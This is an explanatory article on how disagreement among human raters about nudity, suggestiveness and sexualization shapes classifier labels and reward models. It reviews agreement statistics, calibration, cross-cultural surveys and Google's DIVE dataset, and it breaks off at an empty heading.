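# How Disagreement Among Human Raters About Sexual Content Shapes Reward Models

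## How raters' answers about sexual content become a training signal

Companies that build image generators, chatbots and content filters pay people, called raters, to answer questions about pictures and text, such as whether a photograph shows nudity, whether an advertisement is suggestive, or which of two images is better. The companies use these answers, called labels, to train two kinds of model. A classifier sorts content into categories such as "adult" or "neutral". A reward model scores a system's outputs roughly as people would, and developers use the scores to choose among those outputs or to train the system.

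Raters of the same sexual content often give different answers. Most training methods require one answer per item, so someone has to decide what to do with the other answers.

### Nudity, suggestiveness and sexualization

Nudity is the visible exposure of the body, whatever its purpose. A dermatologist's photograph of a bare chest shows nudity, but few people would find it sexual. Suggestiveness is how strongly content hints at sex without showing it. A swimwear advertisement can be suggestive because of the model's pose, even if the model is covered. Sexualization means presenting a person mainly as an object of sexual interest. A film scene can sexualize a fully dressed lawyer by repeatedly cutting to her legs while she argues a case.

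Commercial tools distinguish between some kinds of sexual content. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes a service that returns a likelihood for each of five categories, including "adult", "medical" and "racy". Google Cloud says racy content may include sheer clothing, strategically covered nudity, provocative poses and close-ups of sensitive body areas. None of the five categories corresponds to sexualization. Microsoft similarly distinguishes "adult" images, which are explicitly sexual, from "racy" ones, which are sexually suggestive.

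People can also judge how revealing a picture is separately from how suggestive it is. To choose Instagram pictures for the survey in *The Association Between Sexism, Self-Sexualization, and the Evaluation of Sexy Photos*, Plieger, Groote and colleagues (2021) had 31 people rate 50 candidates on two scales, one for how much clothing the person wore and one for whether the person seemed to be trying to look sexy. The researchers then sorted the photographs into a two-by-two grid, which put a revealing picture in a neutral pose in a different cell from a sexy pose in more clothing.

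Sexualization is harder to define. In *The sources and consequences of sexual objectification*, Ward, Daniels and colleagues define sexual objectification as treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts, valued mostly for sexual appeal. They consider sexualization related but not synonymous. The experiments they review also portray sexualization in different ways. One used seductive body language, exposed skin and sheer clothing, and another used cleavage and self-touch. So some of what psychologists measure as sexualization is again nudity and suggestiveness.

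Nudity requires the least interpretation because a rater can mostly check for it by looking, although sheer fabric and bedsheets that cover part of the body complicate this. To judge suggestiveness, a rater has to guess at intention or effect, and to judge sexualization, they have to decide how a whole picture or scene treats someone. Agreement among raters probably declines in roughly that order.

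### From several answers to one score

Suppose five raters are asked whether a swimwear photograph is suggestive, and three say yes. Under a majority vote, the developer labels the photograph "suggestive" and discards the two noes. The developer can instead use a soft label, which records the share who said yes (0.6), or keep all five answers as separate training examples. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues in which these last two methods beat more complicated ways of keeping disagreement. That comparison was about disagreement in general, not sexual content.

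Majority voting is nonetheless standard when several raters judge each item for a reward model, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diverging Preferences*. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that developers train neural classifiers on targets that put all the probability on one answer, even though the classifiers already output a probability for each answer. After a majority vote, the target for the photograph that split raters three to two is 100% "suggestive", as it would be if all five had agreed.

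Once trained, the classifier gives a score that can be interpreted on its own. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier for NSFW images ("not safe for work", a loose label for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content). It assigns probabilities to four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. They counted an image as NSFW if its most probable level was low, medium or high. Another developer could apply a different cutoff to the same probabilities.

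Reward models for images are usually trained on people's preferences among images. For ImageReward, raters scored each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images on overall quality. For PickScore, as Abdel Magid and colleagues explain, people typed prompts into a web application and chose the generated image they preferred. PickScore's training data therefore captures a person's pleasure or distaste at a revealing picture only as part of a preference that also reflects sharpness, composition and everything else. The trained model gives one number for each pair of image and prompt. Developers use such numbers to filter training data, compare image generators, fine-tune them, or pick the best of several outputs.

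The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

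Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for A and B, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. If the developer keeps a split vote, the two scores end up closer together than they would after a unanimous one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Unlike a classifier's score of 0.6 for "suggestive", which describes a single image, a reward of 0.6 is meaningful only when compared with another image's reward.

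### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters gave the same answer, but it is badly misleading for rare content. Suppose two raters look at the same 100 images and each flags 10 as sexual, with 4 of those flags in common. Each rater has then flagged six images that the other didn't, and neither has flagged the remaining 84. They agree on 88 of the 100 images, but on only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them flagged.

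But two people who each flagged 10 images at random would, on average, agree on 82. Both would flag an image 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and neither would flag it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). An agreement coefficient takes this into account by asking how much of the distance between chance and perfection the raters covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

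A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If each rater had flagged half of the images, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. *NepEMO* (2025) uses the three-rater form for a collection of Nepali Reddit posts. Agreement on each post is the share of rater pairs that match, so a two-to-one split counts as one third. Krippendorff's alpha is a related coefficient, interpreted on much the same scale.

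In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper on OpenAI's text moderation filter, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that agreement between raters and auditors could look arbitrarily high because most text is harmless. For each category, they therefore audited ten items that raters had flagged and ten that the model gave a better-than-even probability of being violations. They scored the raters on these items with F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving harmless items unflagged.

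Labels on tweets show how far raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can differ. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers per language or country labeled the text of tweets, using a single adult content label for both explicit and strongly suggestive material. Raw agreement on that label exceeded 97%, but kappa ranged from 0.34 for English-language tweets from Nigeria to 0.92 for Turkish tweets. Rarity probably explains part of this range, since the Nigerian random sample had 36 adult tweets and the Turkish one had 545. It can't explain all of it, because the French sample had only 37 and kappa for French was still 0.64.

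Raters also tend to agree less when they grade content on a scale. In *HateBR* (2021), a set of Brazilian Instagram comments, three raters reached a kappa of 0.74 on whether a comment was offensive and 0.46 on how offensive it was. *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016) rated sexual content in text on a four-step scale from nothing inappropriate to explicit, and the kappa was just 0.13. Fleiss' kappa is a strict measure for such scales because it treats a one-step difference as complete disagreement, but the correlation between pairs of raters, which takes order into account, was not high either, at a little over 0.20.

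*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in 828 Spanish-language videos, comes closest to measuring how much raters agree about sexualization. Its six raters had experience with abusive language and were trained for the task. They worked in two teams on two batches of videos, and their kappas for "objectification" ranged from −0.01 to 0.49. This was the lowest kappa among the four types of sexism they labeled, for every combination of team and batch. Objectification was also rare in the videos, so a few disputed cases could have lowered kappa substantially. The result is consistent with the idea that sexualization takes more interpretation than nudity, but a proper test would have the same raters judge both on the same material.

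### Calibration against a population of raters

A model is usually called calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a classifier gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70 should be correct. This definition requires a correct answer, but for a label like "suggestive", people's judgments may be the only standard to check against.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) define a classifier as calibrated on an item if the probability it gives each label equals the probability that a person would choose that label. If 60% of the relevant population would call the swimwear photograph suggestive, the classifier should give that label a probability of 0.6.

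Baan and colleagues also show that measuring calibration against the majority vote can make a perfect model look poorly calibrated. Such a model always outputs the exact share of raters who chose each answer. Its top answer matches the majority every time, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on the swimwear photograph is only 60%. The standard measure counts the 0.4 gap between accuracy and confidence as error. They tested this on pairs of sentences, with 100 people judging how the two sentences in each pair were related. The perfect model had a calibration error of 0.25, where 0 is best, which was worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

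*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accepts the criticism but keeps a version of the old measure, arguing that it is closer to what users encounter in practice. This version compares the model's confidence with a label drawn at random from the raters' answers.

Either approach needs a decent estimate of the shares. With three raters, the only possible shares are 0, one third, two thirds and 1, which makes it hard to tell a 60% image from an 80% one. Either approach also requires choosing whose answers to estimate. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems that represent more than one set of values, calls a model "distributionally pluralistic" when it gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would. The paper concedes that it is unclear which group to choose for a general-purpose chatbot.

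### Error or information?

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misclicked or was tired after labeling hundreds of images. Sometimes the instructions are unclear. The question "Is this NSFW?" doesn't specify whether an underwear catalog counts, so two raters with identical views may guess differently. Raters who understand the question and look carefully can still disagree because they have different standards for what counts as suggestive.

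A single split vote looks the same in all these cases, but asking raters the same question again can help separate them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement affected by the item, the rater and the occasion. If a rater changes her answer when she sees the same item again, fatigue or distraction is a likely cause. If she gives the same unusual answer both times, the cause is more likely something stable about her. That stable difference is bias if each item is assumed to have one true label, but if truth can vary from person to person, it may be her correct answer. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check on which assumption suits a dataset better, though they tried it on a language-inference task, where the distinction matters less than it does with sexual content.

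Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of ordinary chatbot answers, with about 10,000 and 12,000 response pairs, and found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. They attribute most of this disagreement to matters such as length, format and vague prompts, and a smaller part to errors. Sorting disagreements by cause also requires judgment, and when three of the researchers did it independently, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6.

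Markov and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a defect in the data. In their experience, imprecise instructions make raters rely on subjective judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that confuse the model. They therefore made the instructions more precise (for instance, medical and sex-education material does not count as undesired) and looked for mislabeled items. The same reasoning is behind the use of policy raters, who apply a written content policy instead of giving a personal opinion. This approach has practical appeal because a filter must eventually show a picture or block it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* notes that measures that reward a model for matching the spread of human answers test its calibration, not the quality of its decisions.

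In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) accept that some disagreement among raters is error, such as misclicks, but argue that developers who treat all of it as error also erase legitimate differences in values. They make two separate claims. The first is that the variation is a useful signal, so models trained on it should perform better, which researchers can test. The second is that preserving human variety is worth doing for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* means "an end in itself"), which no benchmark can settle. They also deny that the need for a decision justifies discarding minority views; courts, for example, rule by majority but still publish dissents.

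*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not decide in advance whether variation in labels is signal or noise. That seems right for sexual content, where the meaning of a disagreement depends largely on what the developer wanted to know. If the question was whether a photograph breaks a written rule, the two raters who said no may have misread the rule. Their answers should be read differently if the question was whether viewers will find the photograph suggestive, because the answer is then the split in opinion, and those two raters make up 40% of it.

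## What people count as pornographic, revealing or suggestive

Viewers disagree about swimwear photographs and about much more explicit material too. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), Willoughby and Busby asked 2,089 people to rate 20 examples of sexual media from 0 (definitely not porn) to 10 (definitely porn). They recruited the participants on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and where researchers also hire raters. The participants were 31 years old on average, and 64% were men.

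The sex researcher Lehmiller (2019), in *What Counts as “Pornography?”*, groups the examples by their average rating:

| Average rating | Number of examples | What they included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 11 | Nude people having sex or posing suggestively; detailed written descriptions of couples having sex |
| 5 to 6 | 4 | Novels and Hollywood films with a single explicit scene; women posing suggestively with bare breasts |
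| Below 5 | 5 | People in underwear; swimsuit issues of magazines; television shows with blurred nudity |

No example averaged above 8. Some participants weren't convinced that a video of a couple having sex was pornography, and others were sure that a swimsuit issue was. The averages don't show how common such answers were, because an average of 7 could mean that nearly everyone chose 6, 7 or 8, or that 70% chose 10 and the rest chose 0.

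Women gave higher ratings than men, especially to more explicit depictions of sex. Married people and more religious people also gave higher ratings, but mainly to less explicit material such as swimsuit issues. Willoughby and Busby found that ratings also varied with people's own use of pornography. If paid raters differ in the same ways, replacing secular raters with religious ones would mostly change a company's labels for swimsuits and underwear. Replacing men with women would mostly raise the ratings of explicit scenes, where the majority label would probably stay the same.

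Kohut (2014), in *An Empirical Investigation Of The Concept Of “Pornography”*, found much more agreement among undergraduates who judged how pornographic various images were. Kohut describes their judgments as very reliable. The judgments did not differ by gender, experience with sexually explicit material or right-wing authoritarianism. Twenty-six features of what the images showed accounted for 69% to 72% of the variance in the judgments. For most of these students, pornography meant depictions of sexual behavior and nudity.

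The samples probably explain part of the difference, since undergraduates are close in age and education. The tasks also differed. Kohut's students looked at the same images, while the MTurk participants rated categories such as swimsuit issues, which each person could picture differently.

Kohut's measures of reliability, some of which are correlations, can overstate how much people agree. A correlation can be high even when people have different thresholds for calling something pornographic. Suppose two students rank five images in the same order, but one calls the top four pornographic and the other only the top one. Their rankings match perfectly, but they disagree about three of the five images.

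### Revealing clothes in six countries

People also disagree about whether clothing is revealing, though that sounds like a more factual question than whether something is pornography. In *Cultural Differences in the Perception of (Self-)sexualizing Instagram Content*, Plieger, Groote and colleagues (2024) extended their 2021 survey of Germans to five more countries. In all, 2,055 people, 1,475 of them women, rated 20 Instagram photographs of attractive men and women on seven-point scales for how sexually revealing the clothing was and how appropriate the photograph was for Instagram.

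| Country | Participants | Revealing (average) | Appropriate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 222 | 5.39 | 4.27 |
| Germany | 916 | 5.04 | 3.90 |
| United States | 179 | 4.55 | 4.76 |
| South Africa | 104 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Spain | 443 | 4.44 | 4.66 |
| Italy | 191 | 3.85 | 4.87 |

Turkish participants rated the same photographs about 1.5 points more revealing than Italian participants did, but German participants rated them least appropriate. The questions about revealingness and appropriateness therefore did not simply measure one kind of strictness.

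Country accounted for about 17% of the variance in people's ratings of revealing clothing and about 13% of the variance in their ratings of appropriateness, so most of the variation was among people in the same country. The German average for revealing clothing was 0.6 points above the Spanish average, but two randomly chosen Germans would typically have differed by more than that.

The country differences remained when Plieger and colleagues controlled for age, gender, religiosity, sexual orientation, life satisfaction and politics, but those controls can't make the samples representative. Members of the research team advertised the survey on social media and sent it to friends, who passed it on. In at least four of the countries, many participants were probably students. The American participants, most of whom probably lived in Michigan, were the most left-wing of the six groups. Earlier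 research had found Americans less liberal than Spaniards about sex, but here the two groups gave very similar ratings. The researchers say they can't tell whether the gaps between countries reflect culture or who happened to take part.

Patterns within each country are less vulnerable to this problem. In general, people who found the photographs more appropriate were also more willing to post sexy photographs of themselves. This link was strongest in South Africa, and in the American and Italian samples it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Willingness to post was not consistently linked to how revealing people found the clothing.

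Hostile sexism, which includes the belief that women threaten men's power, followed a similar pattern. People who scored higher on it found the photographs less appropriate, especially in Turkey, Italy and South Africa. Their scores were related to how revealing they rated the clothing only in Germany, and the relationship was weak. People's attitudes seem to affect their approval of a photograph more than their judgment of how revealing it is. A developer who wants labels for revealing clothing should probably not ask raters whether a picture is "appropriate".

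### Severity and official film ratings

People in different countries also disagree about how serious sexual content is. For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 in each of eight countries. Each participant read descriptions of 33 kinds of harmful post, drawn at random from a list of 66. For each kind, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers combined the two amounts into a severity score and ranked all 66 kinds within each country.

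When countries' ratings were used to rank types of content by severity, with 1 the most severe, adult sexual activity ranked 43 places higher in the country that took it most seriously than in the one that took it least seriously. The gap was also 43 places for sexually explicit language and 39 for sexual solicitation, compared with a maximum of 45 for any type of content. The median rank of sexual content as a whole ranged from 21.5 in Egypt to 43.5 in Vietnam.

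These ranks compare sexual posts with spam, violence and fraud. An Egyptian and a Vietnamese participant could agree that a post is sexual and still want very different fines. The gaps are also only between the two most extreme countries, and each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country. Countries agreed most about the most and least severe content. In the middle of the list, small differences in the fines could probably move an item many places.

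The countries also weren't consistently strict or lenient across surveys. Turkish participants found the Instagram photographs more revealing than American participants did, but in this survey Americans ranked sexual content as slightly more severe, with a median rank of 32 compared with 37.5 for Turkish participants.

Official film raters, who are closer to policy raters than to ordinary viewers, also differ between countries. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows collected the ratings of 5,918 feature films in 44 countries, converted each country's ratings to numbers, starting at 1 for films open to everyone, and calculated how strongly they correlated with the amount of sex in a film. The correlation was highest in Japan (0.59), Singapore (0.56) and Hong Kong (0.54), and lowest in Denmark (0.19) and Sweden (0.16). It was 0.44 in both the United States and the United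 Kingdom.

A correlation doesn't measure how strict a country's raters are, though Follows takes a high one as a sign that they are sensitive to sex. If Swedish raters had put every film one category higher, the Swedish correlation would still be 0.16. A low correlation could also mean that raters pay more attention to violence, or that they have few categories to choose from. Another weakness is that Follows built the measure of sexual content partly from American and British ratings and used the versions of films released in those countries. Raters elsewhere sometimes saw versions with scenes trimmed or removed.

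### The same clothing on different women

Who is in a photograph can also affect how sexual it seems. In five experiments, psychologists showed 702 heterosexual American men photographs of Black and White women in either professional clothing or lingerie. The participants were White in four experiments and Black in the fifth. They rated how appropriate each photograph was for advertising, whether they thought of the model more in terms of her personality or her body, and how well words such as "wild" and "lustful" described her.

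The psychologists combined these measures across all five experiments. The men objectified the Black women more than the White women when the women wore professional clothing, by 0.45 standard deviations, but objectified the White women more when they wore lingerie, by 0.42 standard deviations. The first estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.62 for the second. Clothing had a far larger effect than race. Lingerie raised objectification by 2.16 standard deviations for White women and 1.41 for Black women.

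The psychologists propose that the men judged each woman against a stereotype of her race. American stereotypes portray Black women as more sexual, so men may see sexuality in a Black woman even when she is dressed for the office. They expect less sexuality from a White woman, so lingerie stands out more when she wears it.

The results varied between experiments. Black participants, for example, did not objectify the fully clothed Black women more than the fully clothed White women. The effects of race were generally weaker in the last two experiments, where each man saw women of only one race in one kind of clothing. Those experiments also used more closely matched photographs, so differences between the pictures may have contributed to the earlier results. But paid raters often label mixed batches of images, so their work is more like the earlier experiments, where each man saw both Black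 and White women.

An agreement coefficient would not detect this kind of bias if the raters shared it. If every rater labeled a photograph of a White woman in lingerie "suggestive" and a matching photograph of a Black woman "neutral", agreement would be perfect, and a classifier trained on many such labels could learn to use race as a cue.

### Labeling text and films

Crowd workers who labeled stories for *Sex, drugs, and violence* agreed very little about sexual content, with a kappa of 0.13. Three workers read each of more than 1,000 excerpts from Wattpad, a website where people publish their own fiction, and marked any inappropriate or mature passages. They could rate a passage "none", "PG" if it was mildly suggestive and unsuitable for children or a professional setting, "mature" if it belonged in an R-rated film, or "adult" if it was explicit, graphic or disturbing.

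Sexual content was not unusually hard to agree on, since kappa was only 0.17 for violence and 0.01 for substance abuse, which is indistinguishable from chance. The task probably lowered all three figures. Excerpts averaged 931 words on the main part of the site and 1,597 in its section for older readers, so a worker could easily miss a passage. The scale also mixed what a text contains with who should read it, and workers from outside the US might not know the American category "R-rated" well. There was also little explicit material to agree on, as only 21 of the 426 sexual-content ratings above "none" were "adult".

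The researchers then trained a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, on the workers' labels. Their most sensitive version detected 96% of the sexual content, but it wrongly applied a given label to about 90% of the text that should not have received it. They suspect that disagreement among the workers partly explains why their models tended to overestimate inappropriate content.

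*MObyGaze* (Tores, Ancarani and colleagues, 2025) used two experts instead of a crowd. The experts, with backgrounds in computer science, film studies and cognitive psychology, watched 20 films in full and marked objectification, which the researchers define as presenting a character more as an object, often of desire, than as someone who acts. They decided where each segment began and ended, and worked from a list of 11 concepts, such as posture, clothing, speech and type of shot.

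They also gave each segment one of four levels:

- **Easy negative:** none of the concepts was present.
- **Hard negative:** at least one concept was present, but not enough to make the expert perceive objectification.
- **Sure:** the expert perceived objectification, and the concepts explained why.
- **Not sure:** the expert perceived objectification, but the concepts did not fully explain it.

The experts first labeled two films and compared their results. They mostly agreed about the level of objectification but found that two concepts needed better definitions. They broadened "activities" to include brief actions by one character toward another, such as acts of domination, and limited "appearance" to what a single scene shows. They then labeled the other films separately. The finished dataset has 6,072 segments from 43 hours of film.

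The two experts' agreement on the level of objectification was 0.74. Tores and colleagues calculated how far apart the experts' labels were for the same film, and compared these distances with the distances between labels for different films. The 0.74 means that 74% of the distances for the same film were unlikely to have come from mismatched films, not that the experts gave the same label 74% of the time. The result is good evidence that the experts were responding to the same things on screen. The crowd workers' 0.13 measures something different, so comparing the two figures does not show that training and finer concepts raise agreement.

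No untrained raters labeled the same films, so the dataset can't show how much the training helped. Trained raters in *Beyond Binary Classification* reached moderate agreement at best about objectification, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefit of training.

The evidence on finer concepts is also mixed. Agreement was 0.74 for appearance, 0.62 for posture, 0.60 for body, 0.45 for clothing and only 0.22 for sound. These figures come from another measure, so they can't be compared with the 0.74 for the overall level. When the experts discussed their differences, they often found that one of them had overlooked a concept, and a longer list gives raters more concepts to overlook.

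But the list also helped the experts trace their disagreements to two definitions that needed work, because they could see which concepts had low agreement. After they narrowed the definition of appearance, it had the highest agreement of all 11 concepts. This is consistent with clearer definitions helping, although a single concept is weak evidence.

With only two raters, a disagreement leaves no majority to follow. Tores and colleagues tried several ways to train a video classifier on two experts' labels. A classifier trained on the higher of the two experts' levels for each segment found 77% of the segments with objectifying elements, compared with 58% when they trained a separate classifier on each expert's labels. However, the first classifier's F1 score was only 0.68, about the same as a classifier that flagged every segment would have scored.

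### Does agreement fall from nudity to sexualization?

None of these studies directly tests the expected decline in agreement, because none had the same raters judge nudity, suggestiveness and sexualization in the same material.

The Instagram survey comes closest to testing this idea, and gives it little support. Revealing clothing is the closest thing to nudity in the survey, but participants' ratings of it varied about as much as their ratings of appropriateness. Within countries, the standard deviation averaged 1.03 points for revealing clothing and 1.07 for appropriateness, and the differences between countries were larger for revealing clothing. However, participants rated how *sexually* revealing the clothing was, which takes some interpretation, and they rated how appropriate the pictures were rather than how suggestive they were. The standard deviations also measure variation between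 participants' averages over 20 photographs, which can hide disagreement about individual photographs.

The film experts agreed less about clothing than about posture, although posture seems to require more interpretation. But they marked clothing only if they thought it was objectifying, not just because a character was wearing very little.

The averages in the pornography survey decline from explicit sex to swimwear. They measure how pornographic people found the material, not how much they agreed, and people can agree just as strongly that something isn't pornography as that it is. Agreement may well be lowest for borderline material, such as a film with one explicit scene, whichever question raters answer. The wording of the question and the kind of image could also affect agreement. Everything in these studies was made by people, whereas the 637 raters in a study called DIVE judged AI-generated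 images.

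## The DIVE study of 637 raters judging generated images

DIVE, short for Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation, is a Google dataset of people's opinions about 1,000 AI-generated images, 300 of them sexually explicit. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 demographic groups and asked them how harmful the images were. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier analysis of essentially the same ratings, with more detail on the sexual images. Each image has about 32 ratings. Unlike three ratings, that is usually enough to distinguish an image that 60% of raters would call harmful from one that 80% would.

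### How Google chose the images and the raters

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful images. One prompt in the explicit category is "woman in maid outfit". Participants marked each image they submitted as unsafe and said whether the problem was sexual content, violence or bias. Five policy raters then applied written safety guidelines to judge whether each image was safe.

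Rastogi and colleagues selected DIVE's images from more than 5,000 submissions, favoring those on which these six people had split. Images that two, three or four of the six called unsafe made up 17% of the challenge's data but 53% of DIVE. The share that all six called unsafe fell from 44% to less than 6%. Another 37% of DIVE consists of images that only the participant had called unsafe. The dataset is therefore mostly borderline cases.

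The raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and signed up through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They fell into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations (Gen Z, aged 18 to 27; Millennials, 28 to 43; and Gen X, 44 and over) and five ethnicities (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 raters, but the researchers excluded 70 of them from the analysis for poor-quality work. All the raters had agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content, so the people most upset by sexual images are probably missing.

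Each rater judged about 50 images, so the 32 ratings per image include only about one from each of the 30 groups. The rating of a particular image by Black Gen Z women, for example, is usually one woman's opinion.

Raters scored how harmful or offensive they found each image, and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it, on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all" harmful) to 4 ("completely" harmful). They could also answer "unsure", choose reasons from a list that included sexually explicit content, and leave a comment. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of those comments, reproduces the instructions. They asked raters to draw on their own values and experiences, which policy raters are supposed to set aside.

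### Agreement and differences between groups

Agreement among all the raters was low, at about 0.24, but Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately picked images that divided earlier raters. A random sample of an image generator's output could give a very different figure. The 0.24 covers violence and bias as well as sexual content.

Small differences in scores may also have lowered the 0.24. To compare groups, Rastogi and colleagues used a method from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023). Its version of Krippendorff's alpha penalizes one-step differences as heavily as Fleiss' kappa does, and the 0.24 may come from the same version.

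Wang and colleagues found that 79% of raters scored the images, on average, as more harmful to others than to themselves, while 11% did the reverse. A company that asks whether an image would offend people will therefore get higher scores than one that asks whether it offends the rater.

Women rated harm to themselves at 1.08 on average, and men rated it at 0.85. Rastogi and colleagues compared women's and men's scores for images on the same topic, matching the raters by age and ethnicity. The probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57 that the Black rater gave the higher score. The probability was 0.503 between Gen Z and Gen X.

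All of these differences were statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 ratings, even very small differences can be. A probability of 0.55 means the opposite result has a probability of 0.45, with ties split evenly between the two. A developer who knows only that a rater is a woman can therefore hardly predict her score for a particular image.

The gaps were smaller for harm to others, at 0.52 between women and men and 0.53 between Black and White raters. People from different groups seem to agree more about what offends others than about what offends them personally. The wording of the question therefore affects both how high the scores are and how much the groups appear to disagree.

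### The group association index

A group can give high scores without agreeing internally, and it can agree internally without differing from anyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed the group association index to take both kinds of agreement into account:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that a group's members agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders. Above 1, they agree more with each other, so the group has something of a shared view of its own. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the members don't share a common view.

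To check whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. If the real group's index is more extreme than almost all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the index from the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
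|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |
| Black raters | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| Black Gen Z raters | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black Millennial raters | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| Black Gen X raters | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
| Latinx Gen X raters | 0.203 | 0.244 | 0.83 |

Rastogi and colleagues explained in 2024 that the index is above 1 for Black raters as a whole mainly because they agreed less with raters outside the group. Their agreement with each other was ordinary. But the two younger groups of Black raters have a high index because their members agreed with each other unusually often. Combining all ages hides this, because Black raters agreed less across generations than within them.

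Adding a second characteristic doesn't always raise the index. For Latinx Gen X raters it was well below 1, and it wasn't statistically significant for any combination of gender and age. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the index for 41 groups and combinations, and only three results stayed significant after correction for the number of tests: those for Black raters, Black Gen Z raters and Black Millennial raters.

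The index is a ratio, so it can be high while agreement is still low. Black Gen Z raters had the highest agreement of any group in DIVE, at only 0.33. A company that recruited only from this group could still get split votes on much of its data. The group was also small, with only about 40 raters in total and about two rating each image.

### The 300 explicit images

The index covers all 1,000 images, but some other results are available for the sexually explicit images alone. The diverse raters agreed more closely with the policy raters on these images than on bias images. When the diverse raters scored a bias image as harmful, the policy raters had often called it safe, which happened less often with the explicit images.

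Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, examined this more closely, using the policy raters' judgments as the reference. They calculated two measures for each group, both of which run from 0 to 1:

- **Ordering:** whether each step up the group's five-point scale goes with a larger share of images that policy raters called unsafe.
- **Separation:** the probability that the group gave an "unsafe" image a higher score than a "safe" one. Ties don't count, so random scoring would give less than 0.5.

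These are the results for the explicit images:

| Group | Ordering | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Men | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Gen X | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gen Z | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Millennials | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Every group matched the policy raters more closely on sexual images than on violence or bias, based on a combined score for the two measures. Women's combined scores were 0.52 on sexual images, 0.38 on violence and 0.33 on bias. Mishra and colleagues say the score for bias was low because bias is harder to judge objectively. Policies about sexual content may also be closer to what most people already think.

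Women and men had nearly the same results. Women may give higher scores than men, but both seem to have similar ideas about which sexual images are worse.

Latinx raters stood out more. They separated "safe" from "unsafe" images almost as well as other groups did, but a higher score from them was a weaker sign that an image broke the policy than one from other raters. In 2024, Rastogi and colleagues also found Latinx raters furthest from the policy raters on sexual images, and suggested Latinx raters might be less sensitive to such content.

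That doesn't make Latinx raters less reliable, because the policy is only one standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups. When they instead compared each group with the rest of the crowd, across all kinds of images, Black raters agreed with it least. A reward model trained on the crowd's collective judgment would probably fit Black raters' opinions worst.

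### Panels of five

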